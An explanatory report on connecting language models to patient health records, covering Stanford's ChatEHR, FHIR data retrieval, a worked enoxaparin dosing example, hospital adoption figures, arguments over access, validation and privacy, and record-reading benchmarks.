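# Language models connected to patient health records: relevance, accuracy and privacy

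## What a patient record holds and how a language model is given it

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. It contains the notes, diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and orders from years of care. In recent years, hospitals and software companies have begun to connect language models to these files. A language model is an AI system that produces text from the text it receives; ChatGPT runs on one. Access to the record lets a model answer a clinician's question for a particular patient, taking account of that patient's weight, kidney function and history, instead of only for patients in general.

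*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, built its own system, ChatEHR. It also mentions comparable tools at a European university hospital and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Epic, the leading vendor of record software, sells a range of narrower tools. Most of the questions clinicians ask such tools are simple. Stanford's *AI lets clinicians ‘chat’ with medical records* gives examples from the pilot, including whether the patient has allergies, what the latest cholesterol test showed, and whether the patient has had a colonoscopy and the result was normal.

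### The parts of a record

Some of a patient record is structured data, meaning entries in coded fields. A blood test result, for example, has a code for the test, a number, a unit and a time. The rest is free text, which includes admission notes, progress notes, letters, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Ordinary software can sort and compare coded values but can do far less with free text, which is where language models add most.

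Hospitals increasingly move this material between systems using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for requesting and exchanging record data. FHIR divides a record into types of entry, called resources, each with a fixed layout. The table gives the main parts of a record with their usual form. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on real Stanford records, used the resource types shown for diagnoses, results, medicines, procedures and notes. The types for allergies and devices are also part of FHIR.

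| Part of the record | What it holds | Usual form | FHIR resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Current and past conditions (the "problem list") | Coded | Condition |
| Results and vital signs | Creatinine, platelet count, weight, blood pressure | Coded | Observation |
| Medicines | Drug, dose and frequency of each order | Coded | MedicationRequest |
| Allergies | Substance and reaction | Coded, often with a typed comment | AllergyIntolerance |
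| Procedures | Operations and bedside interventions | Coded, with a report in prose | Procedure |
| Lines | Catheters and tubes in the body | Coded bedside entries and a procedure note | Device, Procedure |
| Notes | The clinicians' account of what happened and why | Free text | DocumentReference |

In practice, the same kind of information can appear in different parts of a record. A past reaction to a drug may be a coded allergy, an item on the problem list, or a single sentence in a discharge summary from another hospital. Information about catheters is especially scattered. The doctor who inserts a catheter writes a procedure note, nurses chart its condition at the bedside, and its removal may be recorded in a third place. The reasons for decisions are mostly recorded in written notes. A medicine list can show that a doctor stopped a blood thinner in March, while the explanation, such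 as a bleeding risk around a drainage tube, appears only in that day's note.

### Tokens, context windows and grounding

A language model learns a good deal of general medical knowledge in training but nothing about an individual patient, so the patient's record has to be supplied along with the question. Engineers measure this input in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once.

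Patient records can exceed these limits. The small models in one recent comparison, discussed below, have windows of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The largest records at Stanford reach 20 million tokens, more than 150 times the larger window. Records that large are unusual, but long ones are common. In ChatEHR's first three months of general use, only about 35% of queries came to fewer than 120,000 tokens.

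A model given a patient record also needs to ground its answers, which means basing them on the supplied evidence so that a reader can trace each statement back to it. ChatEHR relies for this on its system prompt, a standing instruction sent to the model with the record and the question. Shah and colleagues chose the prompt from three candidates. They tested each candidate with five clinical questions about each of ten patients, and a physician scored the 150 answers. The chosen prompt instructs the model to answer only from the notes provided and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. If the answer is missing, the model should explain that the data do not contain it or that it may fall outside the selected dates.

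An instruction cannot guarantee the result, and the Stanford team still found unsupported statements in ChatEHR's summaries. When they wrote, the team had planned but not yet added links from each extracted fact to its exact place in the record, so clinicians had to find the source by hand to check an answer.

### One request in ChatEHR

The clinician opens a ChatEHR tab inside the record software, and the tool uses the clinician's existing login and the patient already on the screen. Stanford's earlier tool, SecureGPT, was a separate web application. Users had to copy and paste parts of the record into it, which made it less useful for tasks that needed a long history.

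The clinician next uses a menu to choose which kinds of data to load and from what period. In late 2025 the kinds available were notes, medication orders, diagnostic reports, laboratory results, procedure notes, other orders, and records that other care providers share through a health information exchange. About a third of sessions used all of them. The model has no access to anything the clinician leaves out, so a search of the past year will not find a drug reaction from three years ago.

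ChatEHR then fetches the data. In Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), the engineers explain why this took several attempts. They began with the hospital's reporting database, but it updates once a night, which is too seldom for decisions about inpatients. They then added live messages in an older standard, HL7v2, but the two data sources were hard to reconcile. They settled on FHIR. The software now requests the patient's entries by type and date and combines the replies into one package, a FHIR bundle. A few kinds of content, such as referral records and information about organ transplants, do not come in FHIR format, and ChatEHR handles them in their original form. The platform rewrites the raw entries in a layout that suits language models better before passing anything to a model.

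Once the package is ready, a component called the router counts its tokens and picks a model with a large enough context window. If no model has one, the router splits the record into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel calls, and combines the partial responses. Stanford HAI describes splitting the work by subject, with separate calls for medicines, laboratory results and procedures. A single call therefore contains the full record only if the record fits in the context window, although the team's project page, Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, describes placing the full record directly into the window.

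The answer appears in a chat window, where the clinician can rate it or ask a follow-up question. Response time depends mainly on the record. The engineers claimed sub-second responses for their parallel design, but the waits logged in live use were longer. Most queries took under 20 seconds, and those on larger records took up to 50. For the most complex patients, assembling the FHIR bundle took over 95% of the time, so the delay came mainly from data access rather than the model.

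### The whole record, retrieval, or an agent

ChatEHR uses the simplest of the three main approaches, giving the model everything within the chosen limits. In the second, retrieval, software selects the passages that seem relevant and passes on only those. In the third, the model works as an agent, requesting pieces of the record step by step, with each request based on the results so far. *EHR-RAG* (2026), a study of prediction from long records, includes all three among the methods it uses for comparison: direct input with the record cut to fit, a single round of retrieval, and a loop that alternates reasoning with further retrieval.

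Retrieval usually depends on a numerical measure of likeness. In MediGRAF, a prototype that Thio, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Electronic Health Records*, built from the records of ten patients, the software first cuts discharge summaries and radiology reports into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and compares the two vectors, A for the question and B for the passage:

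cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A value near 1 means a close match, and the software selects the best-matching passages. MediGRAF retrieves structured data differently, because similarity of meaning is a poor way to look up a number. A small language model translates the question into a formal database query. For example, "What did the radiology reports show?" becomes an instruction to start from the patient, follow the links to each hospital admission, and return every radiology report attached to it. The software joins both sets of results into one block of text, from which a larger model writes the answer. Thio and colleagues point out that combining the results this way means the model sometimes has difficulty matching a sentence in its answer to the entry it came from.

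Retrieval takes little compute and keeps the input short. However, it selects passages based on the question's wording, before the model processes any of the record. It can therefore miss a passage that is decisive for the patient but looks nothing like the question.

An agent can follow up on what it finds. Liu and colleagues gave agents 14 tools, including FHIR requests for the problem list, results, medicines, procedures and notes. At each turn the model chooses a request, the server returns the matching entries, and the framework adds them to the history the model uses to choose its next request. The agent therefore works only from the entries it has requested, never the full record. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* (2025) presents a similar but simpler open-source design, in which an agent program selects the FHIR queries and passes the results to a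 model such as GPT-4 for a summary.

*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) notes that earlier tests of question answering on records mostly had models write database queries for one health system's own table layout. Because FHIR is a common standard, an agent that works through it can in principle work at different hospitals.

Working through tool calls takes a long chain of steps, any of which can fail. The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench*, adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists, took an average of 27 tool calls each. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested in spring 2026, completed 46% of the tasks, and 28% when it had to succeed in all three runs. The agent also had to place orders and write the plan, so the score does not measure how often an agent misreads a record. But some of the errors were in retrieving data, alongside others in reasoning and action.

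It is harder to say how much it matters whether a model receives the whole record or retrieved parts of it. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) asked four small models the same 1,000 questions about 100 patient histories and varied what the models received. The models were given the full history (about 35,000 tokens on average), only the most recent hospital stays, or up to 7,000 tokens of retrieved material. On questions that the history could answer, the models averaged 63.1% correct with the best retrieval method and 44.8% with the full history.

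Most of that gap comes from models that could not handle the full history. With the full history, Mistral-7B produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the average history was too long for Qwen's 32,000-token window. For GLM-4 and LLaMA, which could fit the full history, retrieval was better by about two percentage points. Retrieval helped these two models more on questions with a false premise, where the correct response is that the history does not support the question. GLM-4 got only 30.8% of those right with retrieval and only 12.2% with the full history. The histories were synthetic conversations derived from real records, and the models were far smaller than those that hospitals use, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a system like ChatEHR would perform.

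A more robust finding is that models given only recent history did worse when the evidence was older. GLM-4 answered 83.8% of questions correctly when the evidence lay in the last few hospital stays, but 39.8% when it lay 21 or more stays back. The other three models also did worse on older evidence. This is a reason for caution with ChatEHR's date menu, where choosing a short period saves time but may exclude an old fact that matters.

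### A worked example: the dose of a blood thinner

Suppose a 78-year-old woman who weighs 52 kg has a new clot in a deep vein of her leg. Her doctor asks a language model for the treatment dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner of the heparin family. Without her record, the model can give the standard answer, 1 mg per kg every 12 hours. This matches the current US label from Sanofi-Aventis (2026), which also allows 1.5 mg per kg once a day for inpatients. At 52 kg, the standard dose is 52 mg every 12 hours.

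The kidneys clear enoxaparin from the blood, and the label sets a lower dose for patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear the blood. Doctors commonly calculate it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, with age in years, weight in kg and blood creatinine in mg/dL:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

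Suppose that her latest creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL. Then:

(140 − 78) × 52 / (72 × 1.6) × 0.85 = 3,224 / 115.2 × 0.85 ≈ 24 mL/min

She is below the threshold, so the recommended treatment dose falls to 1 mg per kg once a day, which for her is 52 mg, half the standard daily amount. If her creatinine were 1.2 mg/dL instead of 1.6, her clearance would be about 32 mL/min and she would still get the full dose, although Sanofi-Aventis advises watching such patients closely for bleeding. Many laboratories outside the United States would report her 1.6 mg/dL as 141 µmol/L, and the formula would give a wildly wrong result unless someone converted that number first.

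So far the model has needed an age, a weight and one laboratory result, all structured data. Suppose the patient also has a history of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), an immune reaction to heparin in which the platelet count falls and dangerous clots can form. The label rules out enoxaparin if the reaction occurred within the past 100 days or if she still has the antibodies in her blood, which can persist for several years. If more than 100 days have passed and no antibodies remain, the drug may be used only after the doctor has carefully weighed benefit and risk and considered treatments other than heparin. An undated entry reading "history of HIT" is therefore not enough to show whether she can have the drug. Instead of giving a dose, a good answer would advise against the injection for now, request the date of the reaction and an antibody test, and raise the alternatives.

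If she did not have that history but took clopidogrel, the dose would still be 52 mg once a day, but the answer would also need a warning. Clopidogrel stops platelets from clumping, so the two drugs together make bleeding more likely. Sanofi-Aventis calls for extreme caution in patients who take platelet inhibitors. In an older US label for a generic version, Apotex (2019) gives more specific advice to stop drugs that increase the risk of bleeding before starting enoxaparin, or to monitor the patient closely. Which of the two is right for her depends on why she takes clopidogrel. If a cardiologist prescribed it after placing a stent in a coronary artery last month, stopping it could be dangerous, and the reason for the prescription may appear only in the cardiologist's note.

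In the final case, she is not taking clopidogrel but has an epidural catheter in place, a thin tube that delivers pain relief close to the spinal cord. This falls under the label's boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Bleeding around the spine in patients on enoxaparin can cause long-term or permanent paralysis, and a catheter left in place raises the risk. A platelet inhibitor such as clopidogrel also raises it, so a patient with both would be in more danger than either entry alone would indicate. The label calls for the doctor to weigh benefits and risks rather than forbidding treatment outright, and it includes rules on timing.

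At the usual treatment dose, staff should wait at least 24 hours after an injection before removing the catheter. For a patient with a clearance below 30 mL/min on 1 mg per kg a day, Sanofi-Aventis suggests waiting at least 48 hours, and then at least four more hours after removal before the next injection. This woman would therefore go at least 52 hours between doses with a fresh clot in her leg, and she could still bleed despite the waits. Her doctor thus has good reason to decide what to do about the catheter before giving the first injection, and a useful answer to the question about dose should include that advice.

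The catheter also shows why finding each fact separately is not enough. The waiting time doubles because of the creatinine value, so the model has to consider that value together with the entry for the line. If the whole record fits in one window, both are available at once, though among perhaps hundreds of thousands of other tokens. If the record is too long and the software divides it by subject, the two facts are combined only when the software merges the partial answers. Retrieval could miss the catheter, because a nurse's entry about an epidural catheter bears little resemblance to a question about enoxaparin for a leg clot. An agent could search for lines, old heparin reactions and interacting drugs one after another, but it would first have to identify them as relevant.

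A patient's record is unlikely to contain the threshold of 30 mL/min or the 100-day rule, which come from the drug label. ChatEHR's prompt restricts the model to the record, so the model should report the weight, the creatinine, the heparin reaction, the clopidogrel and the catheter, and the doctor should apply the rules. This fits Stanford's announcement, in which Nigam Shah, who led the project, said that the tool gathers information and is not meant for medical advice. A system meant to recommend the dose itself needs a second reliable source besides the record, either the model's training or a copy of the current label supplied with the question.

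## Three views on connecting language models to patient records

People who work on these tools disagree about how fast hospitals should connect language models to patient records, for which tasks and on what terms, but few want to keep the models away from records entirely. Some want to give clinicians broad access now, because a model that cannot see the patient's record is of little use to them. Others would connect a model only for tasks where tests on real records have shown that it works. A third group is most concerned with who receives the data, how much they receive, and whether the patient has a say.

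These views overlap. The Stanford team that built ChatEHR makes the most detailed case for broad access. It has also supplied some of the best evidence for testing models task by task, and privacy was one of its reasons for running models inside its own secure cloud.

### How far hospitals have gone

The best figures on adoption come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that writes new text, and 61% had it integrated with the patient record.

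They describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the two figures measure different things. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put the 2024 rate at 31.5%, counting only generative AI integrated with the record. The comparable figure still rose steeply, from 31.5% to 61% in about a year. It would have reached 56% if every hospital with plans to adopt in the coming year had done so and no others had joined.

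The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, which has little to do with answering questions about a patient's history. Fewer hospitals used AI for tasks that require reading the record: 34% used it to write discharge summaries, 33% to summarize the chart for nurses changing shifts, and 26% to summarize it when patients moved to another place of care. The survey did not include chatting with the record among its 16 listed uses, so it provides no national figure for tools like ChatEHR. Hospitals with Epic's record software were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than hospitals with other vendors, and members of multi-hospital systems were 16 points more likely than independent hospitals.

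More recent reporting shows chat tools spreading among large institutions. *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026) reported that 1,450 of roughly 7,000 eligible clinicians were using ChatEHR by mid-January 2026. About 70 clinicians at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia were testing a similar tool, Chart Hero, and Duke Health was developing one. In August, STAT's *How health systems are embracing chatbots to query and summarize patient records* (2026) described several large health systems rolling out such chatbots to save time and improve diagnostic accuracy. In September, OpenAI announced a link between its ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic.

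Epic's own tools reach far more people than any of these. A spokesperson told Trang that clinicians used its patient summaries over 16 million times a month, whereas ChatEHR produced fewer than 24,000 responses in its first 12 weeks of general use. The first model most American clinicians use with their patients' records will probably be one that came with the record software.

### The case for connecting widely

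Supporters of broad access point to the work clinicians must do to review charts. Srinath Adusumalli, a cardiologist and Penn Medicine's chief health information officer, told Trang that he goes through his patients' charts the day before their 30-minute appointments, moving between tabs for past visits, test results and scanned documents from other hospitals. Emergency doctors can't review charts a day ahead. In Medical Economics' *Stanford’s ChatEHR lets doctors talk to the chart* (2025), the Stanford physician Jonathan Chen argued that a patient's whole story matters as much as a current symptom such as chest pain, and that a relevant summary would make that story easier to access.

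A model without access to the record cannot help with any of this, and its general answers can be wrong for the patient. It would have suggested twice the daily dose of enoxaparin recommended for the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot and poor kidney function.

Clinicians can supply the missing facts by pasting parts of the chart into a chatbot, but this is laborious when the history is long, as Shah and colleagues found with SecureGPT. If the chatbot belongs to an outside company, pasting also sends identifiable data out of the hospital's control. Clinicians can paste only what they have already found, so the model cannot find anything they missed in the rest of the chart.

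In the ChatEHR pilot, a wider search helped pathologists diagnose a lymph node biopsy. They had run almost 70 immunostains, tests that help identify a tumor's cell type, but could say only that the tissue was malignant and of uncertain type. ChatEHR then found that another institution had diagnosed sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma, a rare cancer whose cells can look like those of a different kind of tumor. With that lead, the pathologists consulted skin pathology specialists and confirmed the diagnosis.

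This is one user's account of one success, and it doesn't show how often ChatEHR misses such a document. However, more than half of all sessions drew on records from other care providers, so clinicians evidently value those records. Shah and colleagues left the benefit to patients out of their financial estimates because they saw no way to quantify it.

The usage figures are more reliable. When the team wrote, 1,075 people had completed the training video and become users, and about 729 of them had kept using ChatEHR for more than two weeks. Roughly 100 people used it on any given day. Diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases used it most. About three-quarters of sessions consisted of a single question and answer, which suggests that clinicians mostly use ChatEHR to look things up.

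The team's headline figure of 23,000 sessions in about three months is probably the number of responses. Shah and colleagues define a session as a whole conversation, and their logs from September 9 to December 1, 2025 contain 16,427 conversations with 23,633 responses.

The financial case mixes counts with assumptions. The table separates them, using the figures from Shah and colleagues.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
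|---|---|---|
| Model cost per query | $0.16 | Measured |
| Model cost per month | About $1,500 | Measured |
| Queries per day | About 300 | Rounded from use |
| Time saved per query | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| Value of clinicians' time saved | $2.2 million a year | Calculated from the assumed 10 minutes |
| Revenue from transfers to a lower-acuity unit | At least $2.4 million a year | Estimate for a tool in use |
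| Revenue from transfers to the community hospital | $2.3 to $3.2 million a year | Projection for a tool under consideration |

The $2.2 million comes from a short calculation. About 100 daily users make three queries each, and the team supposed that each query saves ten minutes of searching:

100 × 3 × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day

50 hours × $120 an hour × 365 days ≈ $2.2 million a year

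The data support the number of queries, since 23,633 responses over 12 weeks is about 280 a day. The hourly rate is a median physician wage from official statistics. The ten-minute figure is not based on any measurement, and the result is directly proportional to it.

Alyx Arnett, chief editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, describes a trial at Stanford Medicine Children's Health in which a model read patients' messages and some of their chart, then drafted replies. Pediatric clinicians thought the drafts saved them about 1.2 minutes per message. Answering a message is a different task from searching a chart, but if a ChatEHR query saved only that much time, its annual value would drop from $2.2 million to about $260,000. Clinicians also spend time checking the answers.

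Even so, the fees for the model are very small. A physician's time at $120 an hour costs $2 a minute, so a 16-cent query is worth its fee if it saves the physician five seconds. Staff are the larger expense. Trang reports that three full-time employees built the prototype in about four months and now maintain the tool, with help from clinicians, students and a 900-person IT department.

Most of the estimated $6 million in first-year savings comes from ChatEHR's automations rather than its chat window. The automations apply a fixed set of instructions to many records at once. Some look for patients who could move to a less intensive unit, which frees beds for new admissions. According to Trang, the $6 million is largely extra revenue from these faster transfers. The two transfer automations in the table account for at least $4.7 million, though one was still only under consideration. The estimate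 is therefore a forecast of hospital income and gives little support to the claim that chatting with records saves money.

Supporters of broad access address safety concerns mainly through training and monitoring. Before Stanford's clinicians can use the chat tool, they must watch a video that stresses checking the output before relying on it for a decision. The team monitors the logs for errors, response times and common tasks. It did not try to restrict what clinicians could ask.

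The supporters disagree about who should build the tools. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Trang that his organization already runs about 1,500 IT systems and that each new vendor brings its own integration work, updates and commercial aims. He wants hospitals to build their own tools and share how they did it. Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at Sutter Health in California, replied that this takes a lot of engineering and constant upkeep, and expects record vendors to make conversational search a standard feature. Beecy's prediction seems more realistic for smaller hospitals, because few of them have a staff comparable to Stanford's.

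### The case for proving each task first

People who favor a slower approach point out that a language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher at the Technical University of Munich, worked on a trial in which a model simplified CT scan reports for cancer patients. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and patients said they understood the reports better. But radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and clinically relevant omissions in 7%.

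Busch told Arnett that he worries more about what models leave out than what they make up. If a summary omits a lung nodule, it still reads well, and neither doctor nor patient has a reason to suspect that something is missing. He concludes that models need narrow tasks and safeguards built into the workflow, at least where patients will read the output. This argument supports his conclusion better than his systematic review does, because it does not depend on error rates from older models. The review found incorrect or incomplete output in almost 90% of 89 studies, but those studies date from 2022 and 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

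Shah and colleagues write that most evaluations of medical models have measured accuracy on medical exams or answers to synthetic questions, which give limited insight into how models perform on a ward. When the Stanford researchers tested models on hospital tasks, most did well at drafting documents and patient messages but struggled to support clinical decisions. On PhysicianBench, which uses real Stanford records, the best model of spring 2026 completed fewer than half the tasks.

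Two of Stanford's early pilots show how much the usefulness of a model's summaries can depend on the task. In one, a model summarized a year of notes for new patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other, a model drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from the data they had charted, and only one in eight was usable. Both pilots were small, with 29 patients in the clinic and six nurses judging the shift summaries. Still, the tasks sound so similar that a hospital that had tested only the clinic summaries could easily have expected the nurses' summaries to work.

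A hospital also cannot safely rely on a product's medical branding. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that NYU Langone Health compared general models with specialist products, including OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and found that the specialist products did worse on three sets of clinical questions. Answering clinical questions is a different skill from reading a chart, but vendors had sold these products as the safer choice, and few studies had compared them with general models.

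Hospitals already have a workable way to show that a model can do a fixed task. Before Stanford starts using an automation, its staff assemble a set of real records, the exact instructions for the model, and answers that clinicians have checked. They score the model against those answers and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Francisco Rodriguez Campos, a project officer at the US patient safety organization ECRI, told Arnett that one reason to repeat the test is that new versions do not always perform better than older ones.

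An open chat window does not fit this method, because nobody knows in advance what clinicians will ask. Shah and colleagues sorted ChatEHR's queries into 849 groups of similar tasks. Of the 20 most common, only ten matched a task in MedHELM, Stanford's own catalog of 121 medical tasks for testing models. User feedback adds little evidence, since only about 5% of users gave any. Anyone who insists on proof for every task would therefore have to reject the chat window in its present form, or at least limit it to tested questions.

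The most prominent support for this caution comes from ECRI, an independent non-profit. Its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first. In ECRI's tests, chatbots gave dangerous advice in a confident tone. Several, for example, approved placing an electrosurgical return electrode, which carries current away from the body during surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade, where it can increase the risk of burns. AI also topped ECRI's list for 2025 (*Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*), but that entry covered AI-enabled health technology in general.

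According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately excluded products designed for health and tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so its 2026 ranking does not assess tools like ChatEHR. Giving a model the patient's record might reduce some of the errors ECRI found, but it would not correct a model's mistake about where to place an electrode.

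Campos told Arnett that hospitals should begin with low-risk jobs, such as summarizing what is already on their public websites. He considers uses that need clinical records higher risk, and thinks the risks start to outweigh the benefits when applications are deeply embedded in patient care.

Some hospitals have followed a similar order. Stanford Medicine Children's Health, which is separate from the adult hospital that built ChatEHR, offers its internal chatbot mainly to nonclinical staff. Keith Morse, its chief medical informatics officer, told Arnett that administrative work is the right place to gain experience before anyone discusses using models to identify sepsis or direct care. Boston Children's Hospital had not yet connected its chatbot to its Epic records when Arnett wrote.

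National data suggest that other hospitals have been less careful. Everson and colleagues surveyed hospitals that used predictive models, an older kind of model that estimates risks such as readmission. They asked whether the hospitals had locally checked most or all of these models for accuracy, for bias and for performance after launch. Among hospitals that reported none of the three checks, 28% already had generative AI integrated with the health record in 2024. These hospitals may have tested it more thoroughly than their older models, but their past practice gives little reason to expect that.

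One difficulty with this approach is deciding what counts as proof. Stanford found an average of about two unsupported claims per ChatEHR summary, and Shah told Trang that nobody knows whether such a rate is good or bad. A fair judgment would require the error rate of a tired clinician reading the same chart in ten minutes, which researchers have seldom measured. Waiting also has risks. If the pathologists had waited until someone tested ChatEHR on outside biopsy reports, they might never have seen the earlier diagnosis.

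### The case for putting control of the data first

One view is that knowing where patient data goes matters more than accuracy, because even a model that read every record perfectly could leave patients worse off if their histories reached people who should not have them. Neely (2026), in *Health data privacy with AI starts before you press send*, argues that privacy depends on where the information goes and whether HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects it there. He suggests five questions for tracing that path before sharing anything.

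Hospitals that use an outside company's model must sign a contract with it, called a business associate agreement, before it handles identifiable patient data for them. RadarFirst, a vendor, argues that hospitals should also be able to prove that each AI workflow controls access properly and uses only the data its purpose requires. RadarFirst's commercial interest in the subject is a reason for caution, but its distinction between having a contract and limiting data is sound. A contract restricts what the company may do with the data, but the company could still break its promises or suffer a breach, and the damage would be smaller if the hospital had sent less data.

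Another way to keep control is to run the model in-house. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a Brussels university hospital whose assistant runs entirely within the hospital's own network to protect privacy. Busch expects more hospitals to have this option as freely available models approach the quality of commercial ones. He told Arnett that hospitals that buy a product instead should ask the vendor, among other things, whether it keeps patient data or trains on it, and whether the hospital can lock the model version, test an update and reverse it.

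Stanford's arrangement is in between. It uses commercial models from several companies, but through its own secure cloud infrastructure. Shah and colleagues list privacy among the problems with buying commercial tools. They also want to depend less on vendors, which is a separate concern because a hospital with complete control of its software can still let too many of its own staff see a patient's record.

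The claim that patients should decide is harder to put into practice inside a hospital. Neely's questions suit someone who can still choose not to share information. In ChatEHR, the clinician chooses which data to load without involving the patient. Stanford's ethics assessments do consider patients' preferences about notification, and Shah and colleagues recommend telling patients when AI influences a decision about their care, but notifying patients is much less than asking their permission. However, patients do not approve each colleague their doctor consults or each program that handles their test results, and supporters of broad access could fairly ask why a model inside the same secure system should be different.

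The demand to share as little as possible also conflicts with the main reason for connecting a model, because a clinician often cannot tell which entries matter until someone has read them. A strict limit on outside records could have hidden the cancer diagnosis in the biopsy case, and sending only age, weight and kidney function would leave out the epidural catheter of the woman with the leg clot. Keeping the data inside the hospital avoids this problem, because the model can process the whole record without an outside company receiving any of it. Local control is therefore the more persuasive half of the privacy argument, provided that local models are good enough and the hospital can afford to run them.

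Cost is pushing some institutions toward outside vendors instead. Boston Children's and Stanford Medicine Children's Health both built internal chatbots but are beginning to adopt OpenAI's healthcare product. Sarah Lindenauer, who directs innovation strategy at Boston Children's, told Arnett that a partnership will probably make more sense in the long run, given the resources required and the pace of innovation. Nationally, Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals with generative AI used tools from third-party developers, while 29% had developed some of their own. These figures don't measure how much data leaves the hospital, because a third-party tool can still run on a hospital's own machines.

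### The factual questions behind the dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, and no experiment can determine how much privacy a faster diagnosis is worth. But each view also depends on claims that researchers can test.

- Do models find the relevant facts in a long record and report them without adding, changing or dropping any? Broad access requires this even for questions that nobody tested beforehand. If accuracy varies as sharply between tasks as it did in Stanford's two pilots, the case for approving tasks one at a time becomes much stronger.
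- What does a model do when the record itself is wrong, old or incomplete? An answer can match the chart exactly and still harm the patient, and a check against the chart would pass it.
- Does adding patient data improve clinical advice? Most of Stanford's evidence concerns use, cost and time, which could all look good even if decisions stayed the same.
- Do busy clinicians notice the errors? Stanford relies on them to verify what they read, whereas Busch doubts that a reader can spot an omission in fluent text.
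- Who can actually see the data once a hospital connects a model, and how much accuracy does it lose by sending less or by running a model locally? If the loss is small, hospitals have little reason to send whole records to outside companies.

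## Whether models find the right facts in a long record

Giving clinicians broad access to a model makes sense only if the model can find the right entry among thousands and read it correctly. Researchers have tested this by asking models questions about real patients' records and comparing their answers with ones experts wrote or checked. The best models correctly answered about 95% of questions about records of moderate length, but one system got none of the questions about change over time fully right.

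### Why a record is hard to search

A search for the name of a condition finds every entry that contains it, whether or not the patient has the condition. Records also list the same information repeatedly over the years, with different values. The invented lines below could all come from the chart of the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot.

| Difficulty | Invented line of chart text | Possible mistake |
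|---|---|---|
| The same test recurs | "Creatinine 1.2 on March 3, 1.6 on June 9." | Using the older value |
| Negated finding | "Platelets low on heparin, HIT ruled out." | Reporting that she has had HIT |
| Family history | "Mother had a brain hemorrhage on warfarin." | Listing the hemorrhage as hers |
| Order of events | "Epidural catheter out 14:00, enoxaparin given 15:00." | Reversing the two events |
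| "History of" | "History of heart failure, takes furosemide daily." | Treating the heart failure as over |

Using the older creatinine value would double her recommended daily dose of enoxaparin, and reversing the order of the two catheter events could lead to the wrong waiting time. The meaning of "history of" depends on the condition. A patient with a history of appendicitis normally no longer has it, but a patient with a history of heart failure usually still does.

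Health records commonly mention conditions that the patient does not have at the time. In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) used software to extract 3,943 clinical facts about 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. About 16% of the facts did not describe a condition as present. Most of these were findings that the notes recorded as absent, and others were recorded as only possible or in the past. Software that ignored words such as "no" and "possible" would treat all of these as current conditions.

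### Finding the evidence in a short excerpt

ArchEHR-QA is a competition in answering patients' questions from hospital notes, run by Soni and Demner-Fushman of the US National Library of Medicine. The 2026 edition had four parts:

- interpreting the question, by rewriting a patient's message as a clinical question of at most 15 words
- finding the evidence, by picking the smallest set of sentences in the note that answers the question
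- writing an answer of at most 75 words, using only the note
- linking each sentence of an answer to the sentences in the note that support it. Every team received the same clinician-written answers for this part, so earlier mistakes did not carry over.

The excerpts in ArchEHR-QA are short. A worked example from the 2025 edition pairs a question about a man's emergency aortic surgery with nine numbered sentences, and the sample answer cites three of them. The competition therefore tests close reading more than the ability to search years of notes.

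The best scores in the table come from *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026), and the medians come from *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026). The first three parts used 47 test cases, and the last used 147.

| Part | Measure | Best score | Median | Winning team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | Similarity to a clinician's version | 31.2 | 25.6 | HealthNLP_Retrievers |
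| Finding the evidence | F1 | 63.7 | 59.8 | Neural |
| Writing the answer | Similarity to a clinician's answer | 36.3 | 32.9 | WisPerMed |
| Linking answer to source | F1 | 81.5 | 77.5 | BIT.UA-AAUBS |

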